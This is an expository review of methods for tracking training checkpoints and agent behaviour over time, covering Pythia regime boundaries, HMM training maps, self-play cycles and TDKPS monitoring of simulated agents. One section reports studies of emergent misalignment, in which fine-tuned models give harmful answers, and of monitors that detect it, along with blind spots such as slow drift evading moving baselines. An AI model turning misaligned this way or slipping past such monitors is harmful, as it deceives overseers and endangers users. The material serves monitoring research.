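With L = 1 and very short prompts such as "I" and "?", Arnold and colleagues found peaks near steps 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000 in Pythia. At each peak, the outputs changed at one checkpoint and then returned close to where they had been, which the researchers confirmed by directly comparing the checkpoints on either side. A larger L suppresses such peaks. With L = 6, one odd checkpoint shifts the average by only a sixth as much, which reduces D to roughly a thirty-sixth. However, a larger L also shrinks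 the peaks produced by real regimes that last only two or three checkpoints.

One peak near step 80,000 remained at L = 6, around the time the weights of one layer were also changing quickly. The positions of some peaks depended on the prompt, so a boundary describes the model's behaviour on a particular probe set.

The input format can also create a boundary. When Arnold and colleagues used only a number as the prompt and increased it, the outputs of all the Pythia models changed abruptly between the prompts 2020 and 2021. This is probably because Pythia's tokenizer encodes numbers just below 2021 as one token and those from 2021 onward as two.

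### Recurrence in the full table of distances

One way to look for recurring regimes is to tabulate the distance between every pair of snapshots and mark the pairs closer than ε. A stable stretch appears as a marked square on the table's diagonal. A return to an earlier state appears as a marked entry separated from the diagonal by unmarked ones. Repeated cycles of equal length appear as stripes parallel to the diagonal. With 154 snapshots there are 11,781 pairs, so a few isolated marks are weak evidence of recurrence.

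A game-playing agent trained against copies of itself (self-play) can return to earlier strategies. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) points out that self-play assumes a version that beats its predecessor also beats all earlier versions. This assumption fails in rock-paper-scissors, where an agent that always switches to the best reply to its last strategy plays rock, then paper, then scissors, then rock again.

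Suppose each snapshot records the agent's probabilities for the three moves, and the agent goes through the cycle twice. Now add a fourth column for an unrelated habit that is 0 in the first cycle and 1 in the second. The distances from the first snapshot are as follows.

| Snapshot | Strategy | Distance, three columns | Distance, four columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Paper | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 3 | Scissors | 1.41 | 1.41 |
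| 4 | Rock | 0 | 1.00 |
| 5 | Paper | 1.41 | 1.73 |
| 6 | Scissors | 1.41 | 1.73 |

PCA of the four columns gives components that explain 36%, 36% and 27% of the variance. A plot of the first two shows the same triangle twice, with both rock snapshots at the same point. In the full space, these snapshots are 1.00 apart, 71% of the distance between rock and paper in the same cycle, so the strategy recurs but the full snapshot does not. PCA can also show a loop when no strategy repeats, because smooth data can produce phantom oscillations.

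Developers of large self-play systems take precautions against such cycles. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), OpenAI Five, an agent for the video game Dota 2, played 20% of its training games against past versions of itself so that it would not forget how to beat a wide variety of opponents. This precaution is not evidence that a cycle occurred in that system. *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (2020) tests training methods on a game where cycles are much more likely, a ten-round version of rock-paper-scissors in which agents remember the last three rounds.

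*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a remedy called fictitious self-play, which trains the agent against an equal mixture of all its past policies. In rock-paper-scissors with exact best replies, the newest policy can still cycle, although more slowly, while the mixture approaches equal use of the three moves. A recurrence table would therefore show cycles if built from the newest policies and convergence if built from the mixtures.

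A tournament between checkpoints tests self-play agents without an embedding. If version 40 beats version 39 but loses to version 10, training has not produced steady improvement. A pattern of wins and losses that repeats at regular intervals supports a cycle found in the distances between checkpoints.

### Anomalies against other seeds

A run is anomalous if its distance from the average of the other seeds at the same point in training is well outside the range of distances for those seeds. Each seed's distance is measured from an average that leaves that seed out. The snapshots being compared should be outputs or summary statistics, not raw weights.

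Leaving the tested run out matters when there are few seeds. If a researcher standardises ten values together, no value can be more than 3 standard deviations from the mean, because an extreme value also inflates the standard deviation. If two of the ten runs share the same extreme value and the other eight are identical, the two can't be more than 2 standard deviations from the mean. Medians, or a mean and standard deviation that exclude all suspected runs, avoid this problem.

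A run can also look anomalous because it learns a skill later than the others. If one seed learns a skill at step 6,000 and the others learn it at step 5,000, that seed will stand out at step 5,500 and look ordinary by step 7,000. Comparing runs at equal progress as well as at equal steps distinguishes a delay from a different path. An anomalous run has not necessarily failed, as with the networks that Mao and colleagues found far from the common path.

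### Hidden Markov models of checkpoint statistics

Researchers can also use a statistical model to identify regimes. A hidden Markov model (HMM) treats a sequence of measurements as the output of a process that is always in one of a few hidden states. Each state has its own average measurements, spread around those averages, and probabilities of continuing or switching to another state. K-means clustering, a common alternative, groups similar checkpoints but ignores their order, as *How to visualize training dynamics in neural networks* notes.

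Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, fit HMMs to training runs as follows.

1. Reduce each checkpoint to 14 statistics of its weights, such as their average size, their variance and the spread of the weight matrices' singular values.
2. Standardise each statistic over the run.
3. Fit HMMs with different numbers of states to 80% of the seeds.
4. Choose the number of states with the lowest Bayesian information criterion (BIC) on the remaining seeds. BIC is −2 × the log-likelihood plus a penalty of log n for each parameter, where n is the number of observations.
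5. Assign every checkpoint to a state and draw the observed transitions as arrows. The result is a training map.

Hu and colleagues trained models with 40 random seeds for each task. On modular addition, some runs went straight from the starting state to the low-loss state, while others passed through one or two extra states and generalised later. They call a state a detour if some runs skip it and time spent in it predicts slower convergence.

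The best evidence that these forks reflect training is that the researchers could create and remove them.

| Training setup | Training map | R² for convergence time |
|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | Forked | 0.98 |
| Modular addition with layer normalisation and smaller batches | Single path | 0.51 |
| ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 | Single path | 0.09 |
| ResNet18 without batch normalisation or residual connections | Forked | 0.91 |

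The last column shows how well the share of time in each state predicts when a run reaches a chosen accuracy. The high values are less impressive than they look because, if one state covers most of the time before a model generalises, the time spent in that state is almost the same as the convergence time. The interventions avoid this problem, but each changed more than one part of the training, so they do not show which part caused the fork.

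### Steady drift cut into states

On CIFAR-100, all 40 runs passed through the same states in the same order, and two measures of weight size rose at every transition. Steady weight growth might be enough to produce such a single-path map.

A calculation shows that an HMM can split a steady trend into separate states. Suppose ten runs each have 143 evenly spaced checkpoints and one statistic that rises at a constant pace with almost no noise. A one-state HMM has to cover the statistic's whole range with a single distribution. With five successive states, each covers only a fifth of the range, so the probability density at each checkpoint is five times as high. This gain far outweighs the penalty for extra parameters.

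| States | Fall in −2 × log-likelihood | Parameter penalty | BIC relative to one state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,877 | 36 | −1,841 |
| 5 | 4,256 | 232 | −4,024 |
| 12 | 6,351 | 1,199 | −5,152 |
| 20 | 7,469 | 3,175 | −4,294 |

BIC is lowest at 12 states although the process has no stages, so the number of states alone is not evidence of stages. With 14 statistics that all drift in proportion and a full covariance matrix for each state, BIC is lowest at three states, because each state then needs 119 parameters for its mean and covariance. More noise also lowers this number. Simulating runs with a real study's noise and pace, and fitting them with the same software, would show how many states to expect in that study if it had no stages.

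Steady drift should also produce evenly spaced transitions, because states of equal length fit it best. Van der Wal and colleagues fitted five-state HMMs to the ten Pythia seeds of each size and reported the average training step at which each transition occurred. The table below compares these steps with evenly spaced steps over the training that remains after the first transition.

| Model size | Observed transitions (thousands of steps) | Equal division after the first |
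|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 5, 38, 72, 108 | 5, 40, 74, 109 |
| 31 million | 7, 42, 69, 104 | 7, 41, 75, 109 |
| 70 million | 6, 28, 58, 94 | 6, 40, 75, 109 |
| 160 million | 2, 18, 61, 100 | 2, 37, 73, 108 |

In the smallest model, the last three transitions occur within about 2,000 steps of where they would fall under steady drift. In the 70-million-parameter model, each state lasts longer than the one before, which would fit a drift that slows as the learning rate falls. The short second state of the 160-million-parameter model is the furthest from the equal state lengths expected under steady drift. In all four model sizes, the first transition, early in training, is the best candidate for a real change.

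This comparison assumes that van der Wal and colleagues, like Hu and colleagues, standardised the statistics over the course of training. However, they write that they standardised across seeds at each checkpoint. If they did exactly that, they would have removed any drift that the seeds share, and it would be hard to explain why most transitions occur at nearly the same step in every seed.

### Returns to earlier states in the Pythia runs

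A run that drifts steadily cannot return to a state it has left, so a return is more informative than the number of states. Of the 50 Pythia runs, only seeds 3 and 4 of the 410-million-parameter model returned to an earlier state, and these were also the two runs whose loss spiked.

Both runs entered the third state early, then skipped the fourth and moved to the fifth as the singular values of their weights became larger and more spread out. They then fell back to earlier states while their accuracy dropped sharply. Their maps diverged from those of the other seeds long before their accuracy did. A return to an earlier state on the map means only that the weight statistics resemble those of that state, and the weights themselves could still be far from their earlier values.

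Van der Wal and colleagues also used the number of checkpoints in each state to predict a run's final accuracy. For the 410-million-parameter model, the fit had an R² of 0.99. That fit used only ten runs and had four independent predictors, because the five counts always add up to the same total. Four random predictors would give an average R² of 0.44 with ten runs. The R² values for the other four model sizes were 0.75, 0.64, 0.41 and 0.03, none clearly better than chance.

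Two runs account for nearly all of the 0.99. Van der Wal and colleagues list one number per seed and call these regression coefficients, but the ten numbers sum to zero, so they appear to be the fitted accuracy scores in standard deviations. Seed 4 has −2.80, seed 3 has −0.57, and the other eight lie between 0.29 and 0.49. Giving those eight runs the same score would preserve 99.7% of the variation. The HMM therefore identifies two bad runs, but this result is almost no evidence of whether it can rank ordinary ones.

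Seed 3 also shows how one outlier can hide another. Its score of −0.57 is well within two standard deviations of the mean but far outside the narrow range of the eight ordinary runs.

When applied to the 410-million-parameter runs, HMMs fitted to the 31-, 70- and 160-million-parameter models gave R² values of 0.96 or 0.97, while one fitted to the 14-million-parameter model gave 0.18. The state descriptions transfer across some sizes, but the high scores again depend on the same two runs. Reliable prediction also required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps (84%), so the method can't yet save much computation by stopping bad runs early.

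### Misaligned behaviour across fine-tuning checkpoints

Fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on a smaller dataset, can change the model's behaviour in ways that people would like to detect. In emergent misalignment, for example, a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code, starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, followed this change across checkpoints in 12 open models. They trained each model on insecure code and, as a control, on secure code, with two seeds. They compared the two versions' alignment scores on completing 240 unfinished sentences. Only two models, with 235 and 671 billion parameters, became significantly more misaligned than their controls in both seeds.

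For each affected run, they looked for the latest checkpoint that did not differ significantly from the control. In DeepSeek-V3.1, the larger of the two models, this was step 8 of 40 in both seeds, when the model had already learned 93% of the coding task in one seed and 100% in the other. In Qwen3-235B, it was step 24 in one seed and step 12 in the other. Across all seven affected runs, the models had learned an average of 93% of the task by this checkpoint.

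Stopping there is simple and leaves a model with most of the skill and no detectable misalignment. But a significance test can make a gradual rise look like a sudden onset, because it detects a difference only once the difference is large enough for the sample size. More test sentences would move the boundary earlier. After training on harmful medical advice, which is closer to the questions in the alignment test, misalignment appeared much earlier, and no early stop retained 90% of task performance.

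Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, looked for a matching boundary in the weights. They report that Turner and colleagues (2025) found a sharp transition in the weights of a small adapter, a set of extra weights trained while the rest of the model stays fixed. Rao and colleagues trained such an adapter on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. At each step t, they computed the cosine between the vectors from t to t − 5 and from t to t + 5, which is −1 for straight movement and +1 for a complete reversal.

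The cosine spiked around step 200 of the first phase, but the spike did not match the rise in misaligned answers. In the later phases, the cosine had many peaks and troughs whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. Noise may explain some of them, because random scatter gives an average cosine of +0.5 with this sign convention. The cosine therefore rises whenever the adapter slows down enough for scatter to dominate its movement. Rao and colleagues left out very small movements, which reduces this effect but may not remove it.

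The misaligned regime can recur, but a difference in answer length between the datasets initially hid this. With the original datasets, the model became aligned again after about 40 safe examples and stayed aligned when the risky training resumed. The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once Rao and colleagues matched their lengths, the model could become misaligned again.

### Whether an embedding warns earlier than one number

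Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, compared a seven-dimensional description of checkpoints with several single-number measures. They found a direction in the model's activations for each of seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. At every tenth training step, they measured how far the average activation had moved along each direction. They then fitted a regression model on four datasets and used it to predict, from these seven numbers, the rate of misaligned answers on three others. They counted a checkpoint as dangerous if the rate was above 6%.

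| Input to the monitor | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| First principal component of the seven | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| Total distance moved by the activations | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

Seven random directions missed 43.9% of dangerous checkpoints, so the advantage did not come simply from using seven numbers. In a matched experiment on another dataset, the size of movement alone would have been a poor warning sign, because harmless training moved one model's activations 72% as far as harmful training did. The monitor predicted only 21% as much misalignment from the harmless training.

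The seven-number monitor was more accurate, but it rarely gave advance warning. Of 24 runs that became dangerous, it raised the alarm before the behaviour crossed 6% in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and later in four. Its main use is therefore to replace tests of the model's answers, which take more resources. It also needs recalibration for some new models. Without recalibration, it missed every dangerous checkpoint of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

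Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, proposes a single number as an early warning. The method fits a set of cluster centres to the hidden states of many inputs, with a shared precision β that is high when the clusters are narrow. If all the centres start at the overall mean, moving them apart improves the fit only when β exceeds

β_c = 1 / λ,

where λ is the variance of the hidden states along their first principal component. The ratio β/β_c equals βλ. If λ is 4, for example, the centres start to separate when β passes 0.25. The calculation needs no labels.

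In one test, Yang disrupted the training of an image model. The logarithm of the ratio diverged from that of the healthy run by epoch 2, while cluster accuracy did so only by epoch 10. But Yang ran each condition with only one seed and chose the thresholds after seeing the results. A similar divergence at epoch 2 came before worse accuracy under one change and better accuracy under another, so the signal showed that training had changed but not whether the change was harmful.

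In another run, the log-ratio rose by 1.9 within one batch after Yang changed how the model trained. If β hardly changed, the variance along the first principal component must have risen about sevenfold, and a plot of that variance would have shown the same jump.

Modular addition is a harder test. The ratio passed 1 at about step 37, but the models did not generalise until around step 8,900. In the control without weight decay, the ratio passed 1 at about step 36 and ended higher than in the runs that generalised, yet none of the three seeds generalised within 50,000 steps. The crossing therefore cannot predict generalisation by itself.

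None of these results shows that an embedding warns earlier than a well-chosen single number. A fair test would apply both to the same runs and set their thresholds so that each raises false alarms in the same share of healthy seeds.

### Checks on a supposed boundary

1. Repeat the analysis with new probe inputs. Use one half of the probe set to find the boundary and the other half to test it, then try a different kind of question. In Schreiber and Goldstein's second seed of Qwen3-235B, the last safe checkpoint was step 12 for general alignment but step 36 for truthfulness. These are two separate changes, and calling either one "the" transition would hide the other.
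2. Fix the rule, then apply it to new seeds. If a run has 20 intervals and boundaries fall at random, the chance that two new seeds both place theirs within one interval of the original is about 2%. Seeds with the same learning-rate schedule can agree for that reason alone, so at least one new run should use a different schedule.
3. Put a null model through the whole procedure, including the choice of the number of states. Steady drift suits an HMM, and a random walk with the run's own step lengths suits a plot of the weights. A real run in which the event never happens is better still, as Yang's control without weight decay shows.
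4. Intervene at the boundary. Start new runs from checkpoints just before and just after it, make the same change to each, such as switching to clean data, and compare the results. Do the same for two equally spaced checkpoints elsewhere. If the boundary matters, the first pair should differ more than the second.

An intervention can also show which of two boundaries matters. In Yang's modular-addition runs, reducing weight decay from 1.0 to 0.1 delayed generalisation from about step 8,900 to about step 147,000, but changing weight decay hardly affected when the ratio passed 1. Weight decay therefore controls the later boundary, where the model's behaviour changes, and marking only the early crossing would miss it.

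## Following interacting agents through their answers

An agent's answers can change from one month to the next even though nobody has retrained its model. Its checkpoints would all have identical weights, so a plot of them would show a single point. To follow such an agent, a researcher has to ask it questions and compare its answers over time.

### How an agent changes while its weights stay fixed

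In *Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-Agent Systems*, Bridgeford and Helm (2026) define an agent as a system whose behaviour can change with its tools, its base model or its surroundings. Their example combines a language model, a web crawler and a database. The crawler collects pages in response to a request, and the model selects which to store. The answer draws on the stored pages, so it can change when the web changes.

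Even one sentence of context can make a difference. In *Consistent estimation of generative model representations in the data kernel perspective space*, Acharyya, Trosset and colleagues (2024) created up to 50 versions of the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model by putting a different fixed sentence about the statistician R. A. Fisher before every question. One sentence praised his work on experimental design, and another criticised his views on eugenics. The researchers treated the versions as separate models, although all had identical weights.

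Agents that interact also store what other agents tell them. Outsiders often can't inspect these memories or the agents' private tools. Two agents with different databases also have no internal columns in common, but every agent can answer the same question.

The method in this section grew out of the data kernel, which Duderstadt, Helm and Priebe introduced in 2023 to compare models by how they represent the same inputs. Helm, Duderstadt and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking the perspectives of interacting language models*, extended the idea to models observable only through their outputs. They found that the pattern of communication between models affects how each model and the whole system change. *Statistical inference on black-box generative models in the data kernel perspective space* (2024) used the models' positions to draw statistical conclusions about the models. It notes that earlier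 researchers had used the same combination of pairwise distances and MDS for maps of mouse brains and for physiological data.

### From repeated answers to a joint embedding

Bridgeford and Helm add time to this method and call the result the temporal data kernel perspective space (TDKPS).

1. **Ask.** Put the same M questions to all N agents at each of T times, with R repeats of every question.
2. **Encode.** Use a text encoder to turn each answer into p numbers.
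3. **Average.** Take the mean of the R encoded answers to each question. One agent at one time is now a table with M rows and p columns.
4. **Compare.** Compute the straight-line distance between every two of these tables, across all agents and all times. This gives NT rows and NT columns of distances.
5. **Place.** Apply classical MDS to the whole set of distances at once, so that every agent and time shares the same axes.

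With straight-line distances, this is equivalent to a PCA of the averaged answers, so an agent whose answers drift in random, unrelated directions can trace the same arch as a random walk.

Bridgeford and Helm describe their goal as finding points whose plotted distances best match the measured ones. Classical MDS matches inner products instead. The two approaches give the same result if all dimensions are kept, but can differ in two or three. The theorems of Acharyya and colleagues are about matching distances, so they don't automatically apply to plots made with classical MDS.

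### Finite repeats add distance

Two measurements of an unchanged agent never match exactly, because its answers vary between repeats. A short calculation gives the size of this effect.

Let μ be the average answer table that an agent would produce after infinitely many repeats. After R repeats, the recorded table is μ + e, where the error e averages zero. For two snapshots with independent errors, the squared distance is

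‖(μ₁ − μ₂) + (e₁ − e₂)‖².

When this is multiplied out, the terms that contain a single error average zero, and so does the product of e₁ and e₂. The squared errors remain. Averaging R independent answers divides their variance by R, so

expected squared distance = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + (V₁ + V₂)/R,

where V is the variance of a snapshot's answers, summed over all questions and all p numbers.

Suppose an agent answers one question "yes" or "no" at random, and the encoder turns these answers into 1 and −1, which gives a variance of 1. If each measurement averages two repeats, two measurements of this unchanged agent have an expected squared distance of (1 + 1)/2 = 1. With 25 repeats, the expected squared distance is (1 + 1)/25 = 0.08.

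The effect adds up over questions. Suppose the encoder produces vectors of length 1, and two answers from the same agent to the same question have an average cosine of 0.8. The average answer then has a squared length of 0.8, which leaves a variance of 0.2. Summed over 100 questions, the variance V is 20. With 25 repeats, an unchanged agent appears to move √(40/25) ≈ 1.26 units. If its average answer to every question shifts by 0.1, the true distance is 1.00 but the recorded one is about 1.61. With 100 repeats, the spurious movement falls to 0.63.

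If V is the same for every snapshot, the noise adds V/R, on average, to every eigenvalue except the one that centring sets to zero. The main axes then keep their directions but explain a smaller share of the variance. Unequal variances are more misleading, because an agent whose answers become more variable seems to move away from all the others even if its average answer stays the same.

A researcher can use the repeats to correct the squared distance by estimating V for each snapshot and subtracting (V₁ + V₂)/R. Another method is to split the repeats into two halves, compute the difference between the snapshots in each half, multiply the two differences entry by entry, and add the products. The errors in the two halves are independent, so they average out. For an unchanged agent, the result scatters around zero and is sometimes negative.

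Acharyya and colleagues prove that the estimated positions approach the true ones if the average variance per question, divided by the number of repeats R, tends to zero. In their experiments with language models and image generators, adding questions improved the estimates more than adding repeats did. Some of this advantage may arise because they divide distances by the number of questions M. If two agents differ by the same amount on every question, the distance between them before division grows only as √M, so the scaled distance shrinks as M grows. A plot from a few questions is therefore larger than one from the full set, and they rotated the plots to match before comparing them but did not rescale them. Dividing by √M instead would remove this difference in size.

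### Changes that averaging hides

TDKPS can miss a change in the spread of an agent's answers. Suppose the agent that answered "yes" or "no" at random starts to answer "it depends" every time, and the encoder maps that answer to 0. The average stays at 0, so the true distance is zero even though every answer has changed.

With few repeats, an agent can even appear closer to its earlier self after a change than it would have without one. The variance was 1 before the change and is 0 after it. With two repeats, the expected squared distance is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5 between an old snapshot and a new one, but (1 + 1)/2 = 1 between two old ones.

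*Adaptive online kernel changepoint detection* (2026) reviews kernel methods, which compare whole distributions. They compute the similarity of every pair of answers, then compare the average similarity within each set with the average between the sets. With the similarity exp(−(x − y)²/2), the average is 0.57 within the old answers, 1 within the new ones and 0.61 between them. The squared difference is 0.57 + 1 − 2 × 0.61 = 0.35, so the change is visible. Using this measure for each question requires storing every encoded answer as well as the averages.

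### Testing whether one agent changed

To separate a real change from variation between repeats, Bridgeford and Helm use a permutation test.

1. Embed all agents and times, and record the distance between one agent's positions at two times.
2. For each question, pool that agent's answers from both times and deal them at random into two groups of R.
3. Average each group, place it on the original axes and record the distance between the two positions.
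4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. The p-value is roughly the share of shuffled distances that are at least as large as the real one.

The shuffled groups contain the same kind of sampling noise as the real snapshots, so the test accounts for the bias from finite repeats. But in simulations with a 5% threshold, it flagged 5–10% of unchanged agents as changed. Bridgeford and Helm attribute the excess to computing the axes from the same answers that the test shuffles. To fix this, they use half the repeats to find the axes and the other half for the test.

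| Repeats | False positives, all answers used twice | False positives, split answers | Real changes detected, all answers used twice | Real changes detected, split answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.2–9.8% | 4.0–5.3% | 82.8% | 68.3% |
| 20 | 6.9–7.0% | 4.7–4.8% | 90.5% | 78.0% |
| 50 | 7.0–7.2% | 4.8–5.6% | 97.1% | 93.6% |

The ranges cover two groups of simulated agents. Splitting brings the error rate close to 5%. It also misses more changes, but the difference becomes small at 50 repeats.

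The same simulations show that a test on a broad set of questions can miss a narrow change. When an agent changed its answers to all 20 questions, the unsplit test detected the change 92.8% of the time. When each question had only a 5% chance of changing, with the same size of shift on each affected question, detection fell to 8.3%, barely above the false-positive rate. Making that shift about 4.5 times as large brought detection back to 92.4%. The test responds to the total change across all questions, so a researcher worried about one topic should give that topic its own set of questions.

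In another simulation, Bridgeford and Helm compared TDKPS with a method based on distance correlation, which tests the full distribution of answers to each question. TDKPS detected far more of the changed agents. But the simulated agents changed only their average answers, which is the kind of change TDKPS measures, so the comparison doesn't show which method would do better if the spread of their answers changed too.

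Bridgeford and Helm propose a less resource-intensive test for groups of agents. It compares the distribution of the agents' positions at two times, then randomly swaps each agent's two time labels to estimate how large a difference chance would produce. The test can detect a group splitting in two even if its average position stays fixed. It can't detect changes in the spread of a single agent's answers, because it uses only the average of each agent's answers.

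### Ninety-nine simulated members of Congress

Bridgeford and Helm applied the method to agents that imitated 99 members of the United States Congress who had been in office continuously from 2016 to 2025. Every agent used the same language model, Ministral 8B, with a database of its member's Twitter posts up to a given date. For each question, the software retrieved the two most relevant posts and prompted the model to answer as that member.

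The researchers recorded the agents 14 times, at the end of the first and third quarters of each year from 2018 to 2024. Each time, they used 100 questions on each of three topics (public health, general politics and sweets) and asked each question 25 times, which gave about 3.5 million answers per topic overall. After encoding and averaging, each topic had 1,386 snapshots of 76,800 numbers each.

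For every topic, they ranked the 13 intervals between successive times by how far the agents moved on average. They then checked whether the largest movements came near April 2021, the middle of the first two years of the COVID-19 pandemic. Their measure, K, is Kendall's tau. A pair of intervals is in the expected order if the one with the larger movement is nearer April 2021, and K is the share of pairs in that order minus the share in the opposite order. K is 1 if all pairs are in the expected order and about 0 if the size of the movements is unrelated to how near they are to April 2021.

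| Questions | K | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Public health | 0.51 | 0.014 |
| General politics | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| Sweets | 0.01 | 0.956 |

Without ties, a K of 0.51 means that about three quarters of the pairs are in the expected order. The four intervals with the strongest evidence of change on health questions also fell within the two years after the pandemic began.

The questions about sweets are a control for causes that should affect every topic. A software fault or a general change in writing style would probably alter answers about both chocolate and vaccines. The growth of the databases might do the same, because a new post is less likely to displace the two most relevant ones when there are already many to choose from. Changes in the answers about sweets did not peak around 2021, so these causes are unlikely to explain the health result. Bridgeford and Helm found changes on all three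 topics, but only the health changes clustered clearly around the pandemic.

The comparison with general politics is less conclusive. With 13 intervals, chance alone gives K a standard deviation of about 0.21, which is larger than the difference between 0.51 and 0.34. The fact that only one value is significant does not establish that the two topics differ. Successive intervals also share a snapshot, so one unusual snapshot can enlarge the intervals on both sides of it, and the p-values don't account for this.

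The number of individual agents the test flags also needs a baseline. Testing 99 agents over 13 intervals means 1,287 tests per topic. If no agent changed, a false-positive rate of 5% would produce about 64 detections, and a rate of 10% about 129. Bridgeford and Helm accepted the higher error rate because reducing it with more repeats would have required about four times as much computation.

The language model stayed the same throughout, so the changes must come from the retrieved posts. For its April 2020 answer, one agent was asked how people's sense of risk affected their compliance with quarantine. The software retrieved a post about a parade that had spread disease in the member's home town a century earlier, and the agent spoke of COVID-19 deaths in the community. An agent's answers could also have changed if the politician had started posting about the pandemic without changing any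 opinions. The experiment therefore shows that the method detects changes in what the agents say about health, which is easier to establish than changes in the opinions of the people they imitate.

The choice of text encoder made little difference. Across four encoders, the sizes of the changes that the group test measured had rank correlations above 0.99. The number of posts retrieved (one, two or three) mattered more, with correlations of 0.81–0.87, as expected when the agents receive different information.

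Bridgeford and Helm reduced the answers to three dimensions and then chose the direction that best separated Republicans from Democrats, so the gap between the parties in the published plot is partly a result of this choice. The choice does not affect the permutation tests, which use the embedding from before that last step.

### Collective change on Moltbook

The Congress agents don't talk to one another, although the people they imitate do. In *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents*, Kopteva (2026) studied agents that post and reply to one another on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Kopteva recorded their posts without asking them questions.

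The main record has 231 observations from April and May 2026, usually about six hours apart. Each observation is a sample of up to 750 posts in three age groups: up to 2 hours old, 3 to 8 hours old and 12 to 24 hours old. A text encoder turned the title and first 300 characters of each post into 384 numbers, and the average for each age group served as its snapshot.

Encoded texts often share a large common direction whatever they are about, which can make a population seem to change less than it does. Successive snapshots of the same age group had a cosine similarity of about 0.96, but this fell to 0.36–0.39 after Kopteva subtracted the average over the two months.

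These figures show how strongly the common direction affected the first result. The two-month average has a length of 0.319. Write each snapshot as this average, c, plus a departure from it, d. The cosine between two successive snapshots is then approximately

(‖c‖² + d₁ · d₂) / (‖c‖² + ‖d‖²).

For the newest posts, the similarities before and after centring imply that the common part makes up about 93% of a snapshot's squared length. The uncentred similarity would therefore be about 0.93 even if successive snapshots departed from the common part in unrelated ways. Only the small difference between 0.93 and 0.96 reflects continuity from one observation to the next. Straight-line distances, such as those in TDKPS, don't have this problem, because subtracting the same vector from two snapshots leaves the distance between them unchanged.

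Centring can also create patterns. Kopteva subtracted each observation's overall average from its three age groups and found a mean angle of 120° between the results. Independent directions in 384 dimensions would be at about 90°. The 120° comes from the arithmetic. If three vectors of equal length L add up to zero, then

0 = 3L² + 6L² cos θ,

so cos θ = −½ and θ = 120°. Any three snapshots at similar distances from their common average would give the same result.

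An apparent oscillation also disappeared under a control. Kopteva measured how similar the posts in each observation were to one another, removed a straight-line trend from this series and correlated it with itself at different delays. At delays of about five to six days, the average correlation was −0.16, with a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero. Subtracting separate averages for April and May, instead of a straight-line trend, changed the correlation to −0.003. The confidence interval allowed for sampling error but not for the choice of trend, so evidence of a recurring regime in such a series should hold under more than one method of removing slow change.

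Some continuity remained after the controls. Consecutive observations had more similar word frequencies than randomly paired ones. Centred snapshots taken three to four days apart had a similarity of about 0.19, which fell to 0.07–0.09 after Kopteva removed monthly averages or linear trends. There was no clear weekly cycle.

Kopteva also reports that the two older age groups were further apart than in shuffled data in 10 of 13 checks. This is weak evidence, because chance would produce at least 10 out of 13 about 5% of the time and Kopteva compared three pairs of age groups.

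The continuity could come from agents influencing one another or from agents reacting separately to the same news. Repeated advertising and automated posts also contributed to the averages. The recorded snapshots don't identify the agents or link posts to replies, so the average could change because the same agents wrote differently or because different agents were writing. Asking a fixed group of agents the same questions would distinguish these two cases, and links between posts would help trace influence.

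### One point for the whole system

A plot of every agent's path is hard to read when there are many agents. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) add a second embedding in which each point represents the whole system at one time.

1. Embed all agents and times with TDKPS.
2. For every two times, measure how much the two clouds of agent positions differ.
3. Apply MDS to this smaller table, which has one row and one column per time.

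The measure in step 2 determines which changes appear in the plot. If it compares only average positions, two halves of the system can move in opposite directions without affecting the plot. A measure that compares whole clouds of points would show the split, but if it ignores which agent is which, it would miss two agents exchanging positions. A researcher who cares about individual agents should compare each agent with itself and then average the distances.

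Helm and colleagues tested the method on five agents that shared information by asking one another questions. Each agent combined the language model GPT-4o mini with a database of stored answers. Of the 50 questions, 40 had fixed answers and 10 had answers that changed from time to time, like the answer to a question about today's weather.

In one version, the agents kept their first answer to a question and ignored how old a memory was. The system soon settled at a single point, but its accuracy on the changing questions fell to about 20%, no better than guessing. In the other version, the agents stored new answers and favoured recent memories. The system kept moving, and its accuracy on the changing questions was much higher. The stability of the first version was therefore a sign that its agents had stopped learning. Both versions answered the fixed questions almost perfectly, so accuracy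 on those questions would not have revealed the problem.

### Fixed and moving baselines

The permutation test of Bridgeford and Helm detects whether an agent changed at all. Agents that are supposed to learn will usually change, so a monitor has to judge whether the change is unusual. Helm and colleagues use a control chart, a method from industrial quality control. It computes the mean and standard deviation of a measurement over a reference period and raises an alarm when a new value lies more than a chosen number of standard deviations from the mean.

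When the reference period was fixed at steps 100 to 300, ordinary learning set off false alarms. As the agents took in new information, the system's position drifted away from its early values and repeatedly crossed the lower limit.

A small drift is enough to do this. Suppose the position moves 0.01 units per step and each measurement has noise with a standard deviation of 1. Over a reference period of 200 steps, the drift raises the standard deviation from 1 to 1.15, which puts the limits about 3.5 units from the mean. The expected position reaches the limit roughly 250 steps after the reference period ends, and from then on more than half of the measurements trigger an alarm.

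Helm and colleagues then recomputed the limits at every step from the preceding 200 steps. The system stayed mostly within them, so the repeated false alarms stopped. But a moving baseline can miss a harmful change that happens slowly. The length of the reference period also matters because, as *Adaptive online kernel changepoint detection* notes, a longer memory gives steadier estimates but delays the response to a change.

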